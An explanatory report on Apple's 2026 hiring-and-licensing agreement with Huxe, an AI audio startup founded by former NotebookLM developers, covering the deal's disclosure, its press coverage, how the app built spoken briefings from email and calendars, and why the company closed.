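# Apple's 2026 hiring and licensing deal with the AI audio startup Huxe

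## What did Apple and Huxe agree, and how did it become known?

Huxe was a small American startup whose AI audio app turned a person's email and calendar into a spoken briefing. By June 2026 it had an agreement with Apple under which Apple may offer jobs to certain Huxe employees and receives a non-exclusive licence to Huxe's intellectual property, which Huxe keeps and may license to others. These terms come from an entry in a public European Commission database. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»*, gives the plainest account of the entry and adds that the agreement is not an actual takeover.

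Raiza Martin, Jason Spielman and Stephen Hughes founded Huxe. All three had worked at Google on NotebookLM, a research tool known for turning documents into podcast-style conversations. Google renamed it Gemini Notebook in July 2026. NotebookLM is much better known than Huxe, and the headline of Mendes (2026), *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, doesn't mention Huxe.

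Apple reported the deal because it is a gatekeeper, a company that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important digital platform. The Commission designated Apple in September 2023, along with Alphabet, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to its report on its Digital Markets Act (DMA) work in 2024. The DMA, an EU regulation that places special duties on the largest platforms, requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about acquisitions they intend to make in the digital sector. The Commission publishes some of that information online, so small deals that Apple might never have announced become public. In May 2025, for instance, Comte (2025) described a similar entry in *Apple reports acquisition of some staff and assets of AI company Pointable* and counted it as Apple's sixth AI-related acquisition since December 2023.

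The main dates in the Huxe case are these:

- Late 2024: Martin, Spielman and Hughes found the company.
- September 2025: the app opens to everyone.
- May 21, 2026: Huxe announces that it is closing the app.
- May 28, 2026: the service ends.
- June 9, 2026: Apple notifies the European Commission of the deal.
- October 9, 2026: press reports of the deal begin to spread.

AI Engineer's *Huxe*, a profile on the website of a conference where Martin spoke, gives the founding and closing dates. Sources disagree on the launch date. Failory's *Turned Into A Feature*, a newsletter's post-mortem of the company, puts the "public launch" at June 5, 2025, but Liberatore, in *Huxe, how the app that generates an audio summary of the day works*, and Bergmann (2026), in *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe*, say the June version was invitation-only. TechCrunch's *Former NotebookLM devs’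 new app, Huxe, taps audio to help you with news and research* dates from September 23, so September is the safer date for when the app opened to everyone.

### Taking a team without its company

An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff rather than its products or customers. Usually the buyer purchases the company, moves its staff to other work and often shuts the product down. Google did roughly this in 2017 with 60dB, an app for short pieces of personalised audio. 9to5Google reported that the startup was closing the app, which it had launched the previous autumn, and would join Google the following month.

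When Apple hires a startup's staff, their new work may be unrelated to their old product. *Apple to Buy Swell for $30 Million* (2014), a blog post about Apple's purchase of the podcast app Swell, argued that the "acqui-hire" probably had nothing to do with podcasts, because Apple already had the world's most popular podcast player and treated it as a low priority.

In a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer hires a company's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company itself, which stays with its existing owners, sometimes as little more than a legal shell. Engineers who change jobs can't take their former employer's code with them, so the licence lets them keep working with what they built. *Big Tech's acquihire deals face regulatory scrutiny, outgoing EU antitrust official says* cites a very large example, Microsoft's $650 million deal to hire most of the staff of the AI startup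 Inflection, including its co-founders.

Huxe fits the pattern, and two of the reports use the term: Scott (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Acqui-Hires Team And Licenses Technology From Personalized Podcast Startup Huxe*, and Küstür (2026), in *Apple, Huxe'un yapay zekâ teknolojisini lisanslıyor*. Usage varies, though. Mendes writes simply "acqui-hire", and MacRumors, a US news site about Apple, used "structured acqui-hire" for Apple's earlier deal with the avatar startup Animato, which contained the same two rights and also gave Apple Animato's patent applications. These terms describe how the Huxe agreement was structured, but they don't establish whether anyone actually moved to Apple.

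Apple could easily have afforded to buy all of Huxe. Küstür explains the general appeal of hiring and licensing deals, which give a big company experienced people and technical know-how without making it take over everything else. The rest can include contracts, debts, shareholders and users who need support. Huxe is an extreme example because it no longer had a running product by June 9. The service had ended twelve days earlier, and the company had said it would remove the app from Apple's and Google's stores and delete its users' data. The people and the technology were all that remained of any obvious use to Apple, and the agreement covers both.

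Scott also suggests that large companies use such deals to avoid the antitrust scrutiny that an outright purchase might bring. That motive is plausible for a deal the size of Inflection's, but less plausible for Huxe, which had raised about $4.6 million in total, according to AI Engineer. The deal's structure also didn't keep it out of the Commission's database, which lists it alongside ordinary purchases. MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition* describes one of these from August 2026, in which Apple agreed to buy the entire share capital of PlasmaSolve, a materials science company. Avoiding review may still have played some part, but the simpler explanation, that little of Huxe was left to buy, seems enough.

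### Agreed by June, public in October

Articles about the deal carry October dates, and it is easy to come away thinking that Apple and Huxe struck it that month. October is when the public found out. Apple had told the Commission on June 9, and the two companies may have signed before that; the date of the agreement itself does not appear to be public. (Bergmann treats June 9 as the day the parties made the agreement, where Rechsteiner gives it only as the day Apple informed the Commission.)

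The four-month gap between June 9 and October 9, when articles about Huxe started to multiply, looks routine. In October 2025 Apple notified the Commission that it was hiring the only employee of a company called invrs.io and taking some of its assets, and MacRumors wrote that the Commission published the information after "a four-month waiting period". Other entries have similar gaps. Apple reported its deal with SigScalr in March 2026 and the news came out in mid-July; it filed the Animato deal in January and the news came out in May. The similar timing suggests, but does not confirm, that the Huxe entry went through the same wait.

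The deal stayed private all summer. AI Engineer's profile of Huxe, with sources marked as last checked on August 28, lists the app as discontinued and does not mention Apple. Anyone who accepted an offer from Apple in June could have worked there for months before the first article appeared.

Some coverage could give the impression that Huxe was still operating. iTouch.hu's *Apple új AI podcast partnerrel, a Huxe-szal szövetkezik* (2026), a Hungarian report and one of the earliest, opens by describing an exciting new collaboration that connects Apple with Huxe "from now on". Huxe's service had closed more than four months earlier. The article correctly gives the May closure and the June 9 notification a paragraph later.

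### How the news spread

MacRumors is credited with finding the entry. Scott says it had the story first, and Küstür also traces the news to it. This is plausible because the site evidently monitors the Commission's notices. It had found the Animato filing in the same way, and it reported the PlasmaSolve purchase on the day the notice went up. iTouch.hu had the Huxe story by 09:00 UTC on October 9, so if MacRumors was first, it must have published by that morning. Rechsteiner's article followed in the early afternoon, Swiss time, and Mendes's that evening. More articles appeared over the next three days, and Bergmann was still presenting the Huxe deal as Apple's latest on November 4.

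About a dozen articles report the deal, all based on the same entry in the Commission's database. Rechsteiner, Mendes and Bergmann link to the database directly, while others rely on MacRumors. The later articles add background on Huxe and guesses about Apple's plans, but none of them seems to have a second source for the terms, such as a contract, an investor or a former employee.

Some coverage described the deal slightly inaccurately. The clearest example is AppleInsider's *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (2026), whose summary says that the technology behind Huxe "has been bought by Apple". The filing describes a non-exclusive licence and does not say that Apple bought the app or the technology. Huxe may still license the technology to others, which it could not do if it had sold it. The article is more careful about the staff, correctly saying only that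 Apple "may" be hiring them.

Two Turkish sites used an idiom that means roughly "to bring into one's own organisation". AppleBülteni's *Apple, Yapay zeka girişimi Huxe’u bünyesine kattı* (2026) applies it to Huxe itself in the past tense, as if Apple had absorbed the company. Webrazzi's *Apple, yapay zeka girişimi Huxe'un ekibini ve teknolojisini bünyesine katıyor* (2026) more accurately applies it to the team and the technology, and the line below the headline correctly describes a hiring and licensing deal.

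Other reports contain subtler slips. Scott's headline describes Apple as acqui-hiring the "team", which suggests that the hiring was complete, although the article says the filing does not show whether anybody accepted an offer. iTouch.hu correctly says that this was not a full acquisition but calls it a "strategic partnership", an odd term for a deal with a startup that had already stopped work on its product. Chawake (2026) puts a guess about Apple's intentions in the headline, *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts*. The guess is reasonable given what Huxe made, but the filing gives no purpose for the deal.

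Other reports described the deal accurately and briefly. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers*, describes job offers and a non-exclusive licence "rather than an outright acquisition". Rechsteiner's subtitle translates as "talent and licence instead of takeover".

Neither Apple nor any of the three founders seems to have commented publicly on the deal. Küstür writes that Apple "announced" it, and Scott that Apple "disclosed" it, but both are referring to the notification in Brussels. Silence would be normal for Apple. When the company bought the podcast search startup Pop Up Archive, MacRumors (2017) quoted its standard statement on such purchases, which includes the words "we generally do not discuss our purpose or plans". Coverage of the Huxe deal appears not to include even this standard statement.

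The closest Huxe has come to commenting on the deal is its farewell message in May, sent before anyone outside knew about Apple. *Audio generation app Huxe, founded by former NotebookLM developers, shuts down* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the team was "moving on to new things", and notes that it gave no reason for the closure. The "new things" may have meant Apple, since the notification to Brussels came only nineteen days after Huxe announced the closure. Scott takes the short gap as a sign that talks were well advanced before Huxe shut down, and may well be right. But the founders could also have decided to stop first and found the team a new employer afterwards, because nineteen days is quick but possible for such a small agreement.

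## What was Huxe, and how did its app work?

NotebookLM, the Google tool that Huxe's founders had worked on, answers questions about documents that a user uploads, such as class notes, reports or web pages. A language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to read and write) bases its answers on that material. The idea dates to mid-2022, according to *The inside story of building NotebookLM*, Google's own history of the product (Gartenberg, 2025). Four or five people working part-time built the first prototype in six weeks, and Google released the tool in July 2023.

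In September 2024, NotebookLM added Audio Overviews, podcast-style conversations in which two AI hosts discuss the uploaded documents. Usama Bin Shafqat, an engineer who worked on the feature, explained the method the next month in *How NotebookLM Was Made*, a Latent Space interview with him and Raiza Martin. Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which could take in very long texts, processed the sources. The script gave the hosts different angles on the material so that each could respond to the other and the conversation could go deeper without input from the user. Audio technology from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research lab, supplied the voices. The script marked places where a pause or laugh might fit, and the audio model also imitated breathing and intonation.

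Martin argued in the same interview that a machine voice reading a document aloud is hard to listen to, and that the material first needs to be edited into something with a point of view. Huxe kept that principle and the two hosts. But the founders could not take Google's audio model with them, and Shafqat, who had done much of the work on turning text into audio, is not one of the three founders.

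Martin led the NotebookLM team. Before that she had worked on Google's advertising and payments products and on AI Test Kitchen, which let the public try the company's early language models. She was interested in NotebookLM partly because she had gone to college while working full-time, and thought that being able to talk to a textbook would have helped her when she was tired after work. According to heise's *Google*, a German news report on the departures, she had been at the company for five and a half years, Jason Spielman for seven and a half and Stephen Hughes for more than eight. Spielman was an interaction designer who had helped design the new interface NotebookLM had just switched to. Hughes was a software specialist. His specific contribution is less clear, but Martin called him a "10x engineer", industry slang for a programmer who does several people's work.

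The three founders left NotebookLM while it was doing very well. heise guessed that they had liked building it but did not want to help commercialise it, since Google had just added a paid version. In O'Reilly's *Raiza Martin on Building AI Applications for Audio*, an interview from about seven months into the startup, Martin called leaving a personal decision for each of them and said they wanted to find out what a startup was like while AI was taking off. Two months before the departures became public, she had told Latent Space that she had nearly quit Google each time she changed teams, and that she preferred making new products to running established ones. Those remarks make her explanation easy to believe, though they don't show what the other two thought about the paid version.

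### From a business chatbot to personal radio

The company's first product was a chatbot for businesses, unrelated to audio. Martin described it on a technology podcast in October 2025 (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 839 transcript*, 2025). A business connected the services that held its customer records, support requests and internal messages, such as Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack, and its employees could then ask the chatbot questions about the data. The team was also building dashboards to show employees information without their having to ask for it.

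The chatbot did well on LinkedIn, and companies asked for trials. Martin said this put the founders off, because they wondered whether they had really left Google to build that. They dropped it and tried, by her count, probably two more ideas before they arrived at Huxe. It's an unusual reason to abandon a product, and a fairly expensive one, because companies were already interested and consumer apps are hard to charge for.

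Huxe raised $4.6 million, which let the founders experiment for a while. Its backers included Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google Research, which fits Martin's statement that the three founders left Google on good terms. Spielman wanted a four-letter name that included an X and had its ".com" address available. Martin liked "Huxe" partly because Aldous Huxley is one of her favourite authors.

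Martin told O'Reilly that the team had imagined an average person waking up, checking the phone and travelling to work, and had looked for a moment it could make more enjoyable. They chose the commute, which led to the idea of using audio. People who tried an early version started listening even before the commute, while they brushed their teeth in the morning. The team built the app around that habit and released it by invitation in June 2025 and to everyone in September.

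Martin also thought earlier voice products had disappointed because they left too much to the user. She owned several smart speakers and used them mostly as timers. A speaker has no screen to show what it can do, so the owner has to guess, and most people soon stop trying. ChatGPT's voice mode was far more capable, but she found it still depended on the user to start a topic and keep it going. Huxe would use information it already had to choose topics the listener probably cared about, then start talking by itself. The listener could join in or not.

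### What the app did

The main feature was a daily briefing that combined news with the user's email and calendar. Huxe's App Store listing advertised it as five minutes of audio to play while getting ready. The briefing covered the contents of any newsletters in the inbox. Martin said she was surprised that people liked this so much, because listening to email had struck her as a strange idea.

A "DeepCast" was a podcast made on request. The user typed a question or a subject, such as the history of Victorian architecture, and the app produced an audio explanation. This was the feature most like NotebookLM, but the user didn't need to supply documents.

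Live stations were the more original part of the app. Each was a continuing programme on one subject, which the app updated as new material appeared. Users could build a station from web addresses, Reddit forums, X accounts or their own text, but Martin said the most popular way was to type a description. She had a station that followed the prices AI companies charge for their models. Her favourite was one a father had made about his child's school so that he could hear about events without searching his email.

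Two hosts presented each programme, and users could choose from many voices. Huxe tried larger groups of speakers and found that almost nobody picked more than two.

Listeners could interrupt the hosts to ask them to explain something differently, go into more detail or move on to another subject. NotebookLM had begun testing a similar "call-in" function in December 2024, the month the founders' departure became news, but Huxe made it part of the whole app. Martin told TWiT that users didn't understand what the microphone button was for, and that the team had renamed it many times. So Huxe still had a small version of the smart-speaker problem, although its users could listen without understanding the button.

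According to AI Engineer, the app also showed visual material on the screen as the hosts mentioned the relevant information. Listeners could glance at the phone only for details that are hard to take in by ear, such as an address or a list of prices.

Huxe's app was free on iPhone and Android, and the iPhone version was in English only. The product was first meant for commutes, and an update to the iPhone version added support for shared Google calendars and for CarPlay, Apple's system for using iPhone apps on a car's screen.

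### How email becomes a conversation

Huxe never published a technical description of its app. Martin explained parts of the process in interviews, but any account of the rest has to rely on how similar systems generally work.

She did confirm that Huxe paid to use other companies' language models and voices over the internet rather than building its own. She refused to say which language models it used, but said people wrongly assumed that a team from Google would use only Google's. She added that developers who spend enough time with the various models find a use for nearly all of them. Switching the product to a different model took about a day, and the team had done it many times, so any answer would probably have gone out of date quickly.

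For a station, Huxe's software searched the web or opened sources the user had chosen, then compiled the results. For a briefing, it also fetched the user's email and calendar entries. Martin confirmed both steps. She also described a longer process that users didn't see, in which the software worked out who the listener was, what they liked and what else they might like.

Huxe had to choose what to include, because an inbox and a day's news contain far more than five minutes of material. Its exact method is not public. A typical system scores each item for urgency, novelty and closeness to the listener's interests, removes duplicates and keeps the top few. Martin told O'Reilly that she thought about selection in terms of relevance, not as an editor deciding what people ought to hear. When the interviewer asked whether this would limit listeners to their existing interests, she said she did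 not yet know the correct formula.

NotebookLM's answers stay close to documents the user has picked, but Huxe chose many of its sources from the open web, where some pages are wrong or out of date. Martin said the app therefore checked facts against each other, looked at how recent they were and searched for conflicting information. If sources disagreed, the hosts would present the different views. She conceded that, in audio, a listener has to hear the whole item to get all the qualifications. In October 2025 the app had no links to the original sources, though she expected to add them within a month or so. Huxe doesn't seem to have published any measurement of how often its programmes contained errors.

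The language model writes the hosts' script from the selected facts, what the system knows about the listener, and instructions about the two hosts. Experience from NotebookLM mattered most at this step. One host can ask what the listener might want to ask, or doubt something, so that the explanation answers the question or doubt. The second voice adds nothing if the hosts only take turns reading a summary. Martin said that writing for a particular person was harder than plain research and production, which she thought was all that similar apps did.

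**Speaking.** A speech model turns each line into audio in the chosen voice. Martin said that some of the voices Huxe rented suited news and others sport or science, and that getting good results from them took a lot of work. Systems like this usually generate audio in short pieces so that playback can begin before the later pieces are ready. Many speech models can also produce timestamps for each word. Inworld, a company that sells such models, offers them for uses such as live captions. An app could use these timestamps to show a picture or a calendar entry exactly when a host mentions it. Huxe's app had this effect, but whether it used timestamps to achieve it is unknown.

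When a listener interrupts to ask a question, apps usually use a chain of three models. One turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. Infrastructure companies such as LiveKit sell access to all three as a package. Resuming the programme afterwards is harder than answering. The software has to track exactly where the audio stopped, because it has normally written, and perhaps already voiced, lines that the listener never heard. It gives the language model the part that was played, the question and the part still to come. The model can then answer, drop whatever the answer has made redundant, and write a sentence that leads back into the programme.

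All of this has to happen fast enough to feel like conversation. Martin told O'Reilly that her team was always trying to reduce the delay, and that model companies still needed to improve basics such as handling interruptions. Running everything on the phone could have avoided sending data over the internet, but she thought fitting both a language model and a voice model onto a device was still so hard that most developers would go back to commercial models.

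### One morning, worked through

Nora, a hypothetical listener, has a budget meeting at 10:00 and a flight at 18:40 on her calendar for Tuesday. Forty emails have arrived overnight. In one, a colleague moves the meeting to 9:30. In another, her son's school says it needs a permission form that day. A third is a newsletter about batteries that she subscribes to but rarely opens, and the other thirty-seven are receipts, advertising and messages that can wait.

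The software fetches all this and discards most of it. The meeting and the form score highly because both have deadlines within hours. The software includes the newsletter because Nora has a station about electric cars. The flight prompts a search. Martin said in interviews that Huxe could look up a flight by its number alone, without telling the outside service who was travelling. In this example, the search shows that the flight is running fifty minutes late.

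The software then finds that the calendar puts the meeting at 10:00 but the email puts it at 9:30. Relying on the calendar would make Nora half an hour late, while always relying on the newest message might change her schedule because of a mere suggestion. The safest script says that the calendar still shows ten o'clock, but a message last night moved the meeting to half past nine.

The language model now writes about 700 words, or five minutes of speech. One host opens with the meeting, and the other brings up the school form, whose details appear on Nora's screen. They go on to the flight. When Nora hears about the delay, she interrupts to ask whether she will still catch the last train home from the airport. The audio stops, and the software records that she has heard about the delay but not the battery story. It looks up the train times, one host answers, and the conversation moves on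 to the newsletter. Without a record of where she interrupted, the hosts might announce the delay again or refer to a battery story she never heard.

### What happened to people's email?

A briefing like Nora's requires access to an entire inbox. *The app that reads your inbox and turns it into a podcast* (2026) points out that inboxes hold medical correspondence, financial statements and intimate messages, and that giving any third party access to them is risky, whatever its intentions. According to the article's summary of Huxe's privacy policy, the company did not sell personal data and never used Gmail or Google Calendar data to train AI models.

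Martin's statements about storage are harder to reconcile. She told TWiT that Huxe did not store email or calendar data and fetched it only when it needed to present the information. But in the earlier O'Reilly interview, she said that remembering a user between sessions required a durable store of "context", which Huxe kept on its own side, passing as little of it as possible to the outside models.

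Both can be true if Huxe fetched the messages afresh each time and kept only conclusions about the user. In Nora's case, it might discard the airline's email and keep a note that she flies to the same city every month. The note would contain much less data but may be just as revealing. Martin didn't specify in either interview what the stored context contained, so her October statement supports the claim that Huxe did not keep the emails themselves, but not that it kept nothing it had learned from them. According to Huxe's App Store listing, the app might also collect "user content" and usage data and link them to a person's identity. User content is a broad category that could include something as harmless as the description someone typed for a station.

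To summarise an email with a rented model, Huxe had to send the model's provider at least some of the text. Martin said Huxe chose models whose providers did not train on the data it sent them, but she did not discuss how long they kept it.

Huxe listened only when users turned it on, whereas a smart speaker keeps its microphone on all the time to detect its wake word. Martin thought an always-on device would probably be more useful but doubted that consumers were ready for one.

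### How people took to it

The hosts of the TWiT programme tried the app, though not systematically, and disagreed about it. Leo Laporte, a broadcaster with about forty years in radio, found it fun and said he would be worried if he still worked in radio, but the AI voices made him cringe a little. He had noticed no false statements so far. That did not reassure Paris Martineau, an investigative journalist, because listeners who don't already know the answer have trouble spotting mistakes. She might have used Huxe for newsletters unrelated to her job, but not for work. Jeff Jarvis, who has taught journalism for years, liked the idea of questioning the app's hosts about scientific papers he had trouble following.

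The public numbers are small. The App Store listing shows an average of 4.6 out of 5 from 269 ratings, though people who rate an app are rarely typical of its users. Huxe's community on the chat service Discord had passed 4,000 members by October 2025. A year earlier, the community for NotebookLM, which had the advantage of Google's name, had about 65,000. Huxe does not appear to have published its downloads or active users, and when the TWiT hosts asked Martin how many stations existed, she said she didn't know.

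Besides the morning listeners, Martin said, some people played Huxe several times a day for long periods and told the team that it kept them company while they worked. Most newcomers only listened, but the longer people used the app, the more they talked to it. Martin gave no figures for this, and the pattern may have appeared because people who disliked talking to the app stopped using it. She saw it as a reason not to charge for the app too early, because a paywall would have cut short the period in which people's habits changed.

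## Why did Huxe close in May 2026?

Huxe did not tell users why it was closing. In a closure notice posted on May 21, Huxe (2026) said only that the team was moving on and would not develop the product further. The app left Apple's and Google's stores the same day. People who had already installed it could keep listening until 10 a.m. Pacific time on May 28, and the company would permanently delete all user data on May 29.

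Outsiders have suggested two reasons. Large companies were adding AI-made podcasts to products people already used, which left less room for a separate app. The founders may also have been negotiating with Apple already. Nobody from Huxe appears to have confirmed either.

### Competition from larger companies

Failory made the fullest case for the first reason, before the Apple deal became public. It argued that a personal briefing fits naturally into a product from Google, Spotify or Amazon, because those companies already have people's accounts and data. Huxe had to persuade strangers to download an app and then give it access to their email. Failory added that a briefing saves little time if listeners check their email afterwards in case it missed something, and that bad audio is harder to tolerate than bad text because listeners can't skim it. These are good reasons why an app like Huxe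 might struggle, but Failory cited no usage figures and nobody from the company, so they don't show that Huxe did struggle.

The newsletter's subtitle was blunter: "Huxe shut down the week Spotify copied their idea". Whether anyone copied Huxe depends on which part of the app is being compared.

Turning documents into podcasts was common by then. Google (2025) brought NotebookLM's two-host conversations to its Gemini app in March 2025. In a November update to its business software, Google (2025) added a one-click version for PDFs in Google Drive. Adobe (2026) followed in January with a feature in Acrobat, its PDF software, that makes audio summaries of files and web links the user gathers. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Adobe suggested that families could combine school newsletters and calendars into a weekly audio update. This was similar to what Huxe did, except that someone in the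 family would have to collect the newsletters every week.

Amazon competed more directly with DeepCasts, the podcasts Huxe made on request. Its Alexa Podcasts feature began rolling out in the United States on May 18, three days before Huxe's notice, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI* (2026). Users name a topic, and Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, proposes an outline. They can change the length or direction before it generates an episode with two AI hosts. Prime members paid nothing extra. The episodes drew on more than 200 licensed news publications, while Huxe had relied largely on the open web.

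Alexa Podcasts did not use private information, though. Amazon said it was still considering personalised news briefings and audio made from a user's own documents. Alexa+ can read out a briefing, which Amazon's *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?* describes as made from licensed news, and it can summarise the user's calendar on request. But it would give these as two separate answers, and neither would draw on the user's inbox.

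### Did anyone else turn email and calendars into audio?

Google's Daily Brief, which Jetstream's *Gemini Daily Brief* (2026) dates to May 19, uses the same private sources as Huxe. It gathers urgent messages from Gmail and events from Google Calendar, ranks them by priority and suggests what to do next. But it was text rather than audio. Google called it "skimmable" and offered it first to paying subscribers in the US (*The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, 2026).

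Google released a spoken version of Daily Brief on August 26, three months after Huxe's service ended. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) explained that people could now ask for their brief aloud in Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, and follow it with questions or instructions. Android Central's *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription fee* reported that Google later made Daily Brief free in the US. That makes it a strong rival to Huxe's former app.

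Google had also tested an audio briefing much earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s new Search Labs experiment delivers daily audio news updates* (January 2025) described Daily Listen, a five-minute programme in the Google app. It covered stories matching interests that Google inferred from the user's history with its services, but did not include email. Daily Listen came out months before Huxe's app, so Google's interest in the idea is unlikely to have surprised the founders.

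Spotify came closest to matching Huxe's briefing. On May 7 it released Save to Spotify, a tool that lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) add audio it has made to the user's Spotify library. Spotify's *Create, Control, and Personalize Your Listening Across Every Moment* and related posts suggested asking an agent for a morning brief that flags meetings needing preparation. A determined person could get something like Huxe's briefing inside Spotify two weeks before Huxe closed. But the agent had to create the briefing, and the user had to install a command-line tool from GitHub, a site for sharing code, as MacRumors' *Spotify Now Plays Personal Podcasts Generated by Your AI Agent* (2026) explained. Few of Huxe's casual listeners would have gone to that trouble.

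The bigger news came at Spotify's investor day, which Spotify (2026) dates to May 21, the same day as Huxe's notice. The company announced two products there:

- **Personal Podcasts** would let listeners type a request and receive a private episode, once or on a daily or weekly schedule. The episodes would draw on general knowledge, the person's listening history and any text, PDFs or links they added. Spotify promised the feature to Premium subscribers in the US the following month, with a limited number of credits.
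- **Studio** was a desktop app that could connect to a person's inbox, calendar and notes. Spotify's example was a daily audio brief for a road trip through Italy, based on the traveller's calendar and bookings.

Studio does almost exactly what Huxe's morning briefing did. Spotify says it can make a podcast that prepares the listener for the day using their calendar, inbox, tasks and interests. But on May 21 Spotify said only that Studio would reach selected users "in the coming weeks". Huxe needed only a phone, but according to Spotify's *Meet Studio*, Studio is a research preview for some Premium subscribers with Macs, and the computer has to be on for a scheduled briefing to run.

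One Spotify feature did go live that day, letting Premium subscribers in the US, Sweden and Ireland ask questions about a podcast while they listened, much as Huxe's users could interrupt its hosts. But none of the four companies yet offered ordinary listeners a finished audio briefing drawn from their private email and calendar.

The dates also make Spotify's announcement an unlikely cause of the closure. Huxe withdrew its app and published a shutdown schedule on the day of the investor event, so the founders had presumably decided earlier. Amazon's and Google's launches were only two or three days old. If competition drove the decision, the founders were mostly responding to competition they expected. That is easy to believe, because Daily Brief grew out of CC, an experiment Google had already released to the public.

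### How far $4.6 million goes

Because its app was free, Huxe depended mainly on the $4.6 million it had raised. Competition could hurt the company even before it lost any listeners, by making it harder to raise more money.

Huxe has not published accounts, so these are only rough estimates of its spending. Failory dates the funding to September 2025. Huxe would have had to spend $575,000 a month to use it all in the eight months before the closure, which seems a lot for a small startup. Spread over the roughly eighteen months between the company's founding and its closure, the same money comes to about $256,000 a month. Ten employees who each cost $200,000 a year would use about $167,000 of that, leaving the rest for AI models, voices and other expenses. A company of that size could have been nearly out of money by May. With five employees and modest other expenses, it could have had half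 left.

Another problem was that Huxe's costs rose with its audience. A radio programme costs about the same to make however many people hear it, but Huxe made each briefing for one person and paid other companies for the models. If a five-minute briefing cost five cents, which is only an assumption, a daily listener would cost about $18 a year, and 100,000 of them about $1.8 million. Someone who played three hours of freshly made audio a day would cost more than $650 a year. Stations could spread the cost if several people listened to the same one. Even so, Huxe's heaviest users, who paid nothing, were probably its most expensive.

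So success would have made Huxe need new investment sooner. Any investor it approached in spring 2026 would have asked why people would eventually pay for the app if their existing Google or Spotify subscription was going to include something similar. This seems the most convincing explanation of how competition could have closed Huxe, since it doesn't require any rival to have matched the app yet. But there is no public sign that the founders tried to raise more money and failed.

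### Was Apple already negotiating?

Scott took the nineteen days between the closure notice and Apple's filing as a sign of advanced talks. Only twelve of those were working days, because of weekends and Memorial Day.

The talks probably began before May 21. If Apple first got in touch after reading the notice, the two companies had those twelve days to meet, agree which employees Apple could approach, settle the terms of a licence and prepare the filing. Apple's lawyers would normally also check that Huxe owned what it was licensing, and Huxe's investors might have needed to approve the deal. A very small company with no product left to run could still do all this in that time.

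The notice offers only weak support. Huxe wrote that "the team" was moving on, which may mean that its members expected to stay together, and confidential talks would have been a good reason not to explain the closure. But startups often use phrases like that when they close, whether or not they have a deal. The quick deletion of user data doesn't tell us much either, because a company that had read people's email should delete their data with or without a deal.

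Even if the talks started before the notice, Apple may not have caused the closure. Founders who see no future for their product often look for a company to hire the team before they tell users. Huxe's founders could have done this with Apple, or Apple could have approached them while the app was doing well and made an offer they preferred to carrying on. Both explanations are equally consistent with the nineteen days.

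Competition and the Apple deal could easily both have contributed to the closure. If the founders expected Google and Spotify to offer similar briefings and doubted that they could raise another round, Apple's offer would have looked much more attractive than it would to a well-funded, fast-growing company. Competition would then explain why they were willing to give up the app, and the offer would explain why they closed it in May at such short notice. This is probably the best explanation, but it remains a guess because neither company has said when they first spoke.

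The founders may also have wanted to do something else. They had already dropped their business chatbot while companies were asking to try it, and they might have been willing to close Huxe while it still had loyal listeners and some money.

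## What does the agreement give Apple, and what does it leave out?

The job-offer term probably lifts restrictions on hiring Huxe's staff and protects Apple from a lawsuit over the hiring. Without such restrictions, Apple could have offered them jobs with no agreement, since American companies routinely recruit from each other. But when a large company discusses a deal with a startup, the two usually sign a confidentiality agreement first, and it often bars the larger one from recruiting the startup's staff if the talks fail. Founders may also have promised their company that they won't take colleagues with them to a new employer.

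Apple doesn't have to use this right. Rechsteiner notes that the filing doesn't show which employees Apple could hire or whether anyone had already moved. "Certain" employees could mean the three founders, a few engineers or almost everyone. Huxe doesn't seem to have published its staff size, so it's also unclear how many people the term leaves out.

We can infer little from the lack of any word on acceptances, because gatekeepers have to notify the Commission before they carry out a deal, so there may have been none to report on June 9. Apple used similar language in its filing on Ascend.io, a data automation company. Evans (2026), in *Apple acquires Sean Knapp’s Ascend.io*, quotes that filing as letting Apple "make employment offers to and hire certain employees". Evans thought Ascend's chief executive could be good at explaining Apple's AI work, "assuming he joins". It is also uncertain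 whether Huxe's founders will join Apple.

Still, Apple probably expected some people to accept job offers when it signed. Buyers in deals like this normally talk to the most important employees first, and may refuse to pay until those people have joined. The founders are the obvious candidates because of their work on NotebookLM, so Apple probably wanted at least one of them, though nobody has confirmed this.

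### Where are the founders now?

AI Engineer's conference profile of Raiza Martin still listed her as Huxe's co-founder in September 2026 and gave no new employer. This is weak evidence that she hadn't joined Apple, because the page gives her affiliation as of 2025, when Huxe's app was new. Neither Martin nor Spielman seems to have announced a new job since Huxe closed, and the October reports don't name a new employer for Hughes.

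People who join Apple often say little about their work there, and many people take months to update their online profiles. The founders could be at Apple, taking time off or working on another startup.

### What the licence allows

Apple's non-exclusive licence lets it use intellectual property in ways Huxe could otherwise forbid, but Huxe can give others the same permission. An exclusive licence would have prevented Huxe from doing so, and an assignment would have made Apple the owner.

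If, for example, the licence covers Huxe's code for resuming a programme after a listener interrupts, Apple could use that code in its own software. Huxe could also license the same code to Samsung, and Apple normally couldn't prevent that. Apple also usually couldn't sue a company that copied the code without permission, because under US law that right generally belongs to the owner or an exclusive licensee.

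Apple's filing doesn't list the rights involved, but three kinds are likely. Copyright protects Huxe's code, its screen designs and probably at least some of the written instructions it gave to language models. It doesn't protect the idea of a spoken briefing, so Apple could have built one from scratch without Huxe's permission.

A patent is stronger in this respect because it can stop someone who invented the same thing independently. It is unclear whether Huxe applied for any patents. US patent applications normally become public eighteen months after filing, so any that Huxe filed after early June 2025, about when it invited its first users, could still be secret.

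Trade secrets are useful information that a company keeps confidential. For Huxe, these might include its test results, its method for ranking a morning's emails, or the settings that made a voice licensed from another company sound natural.

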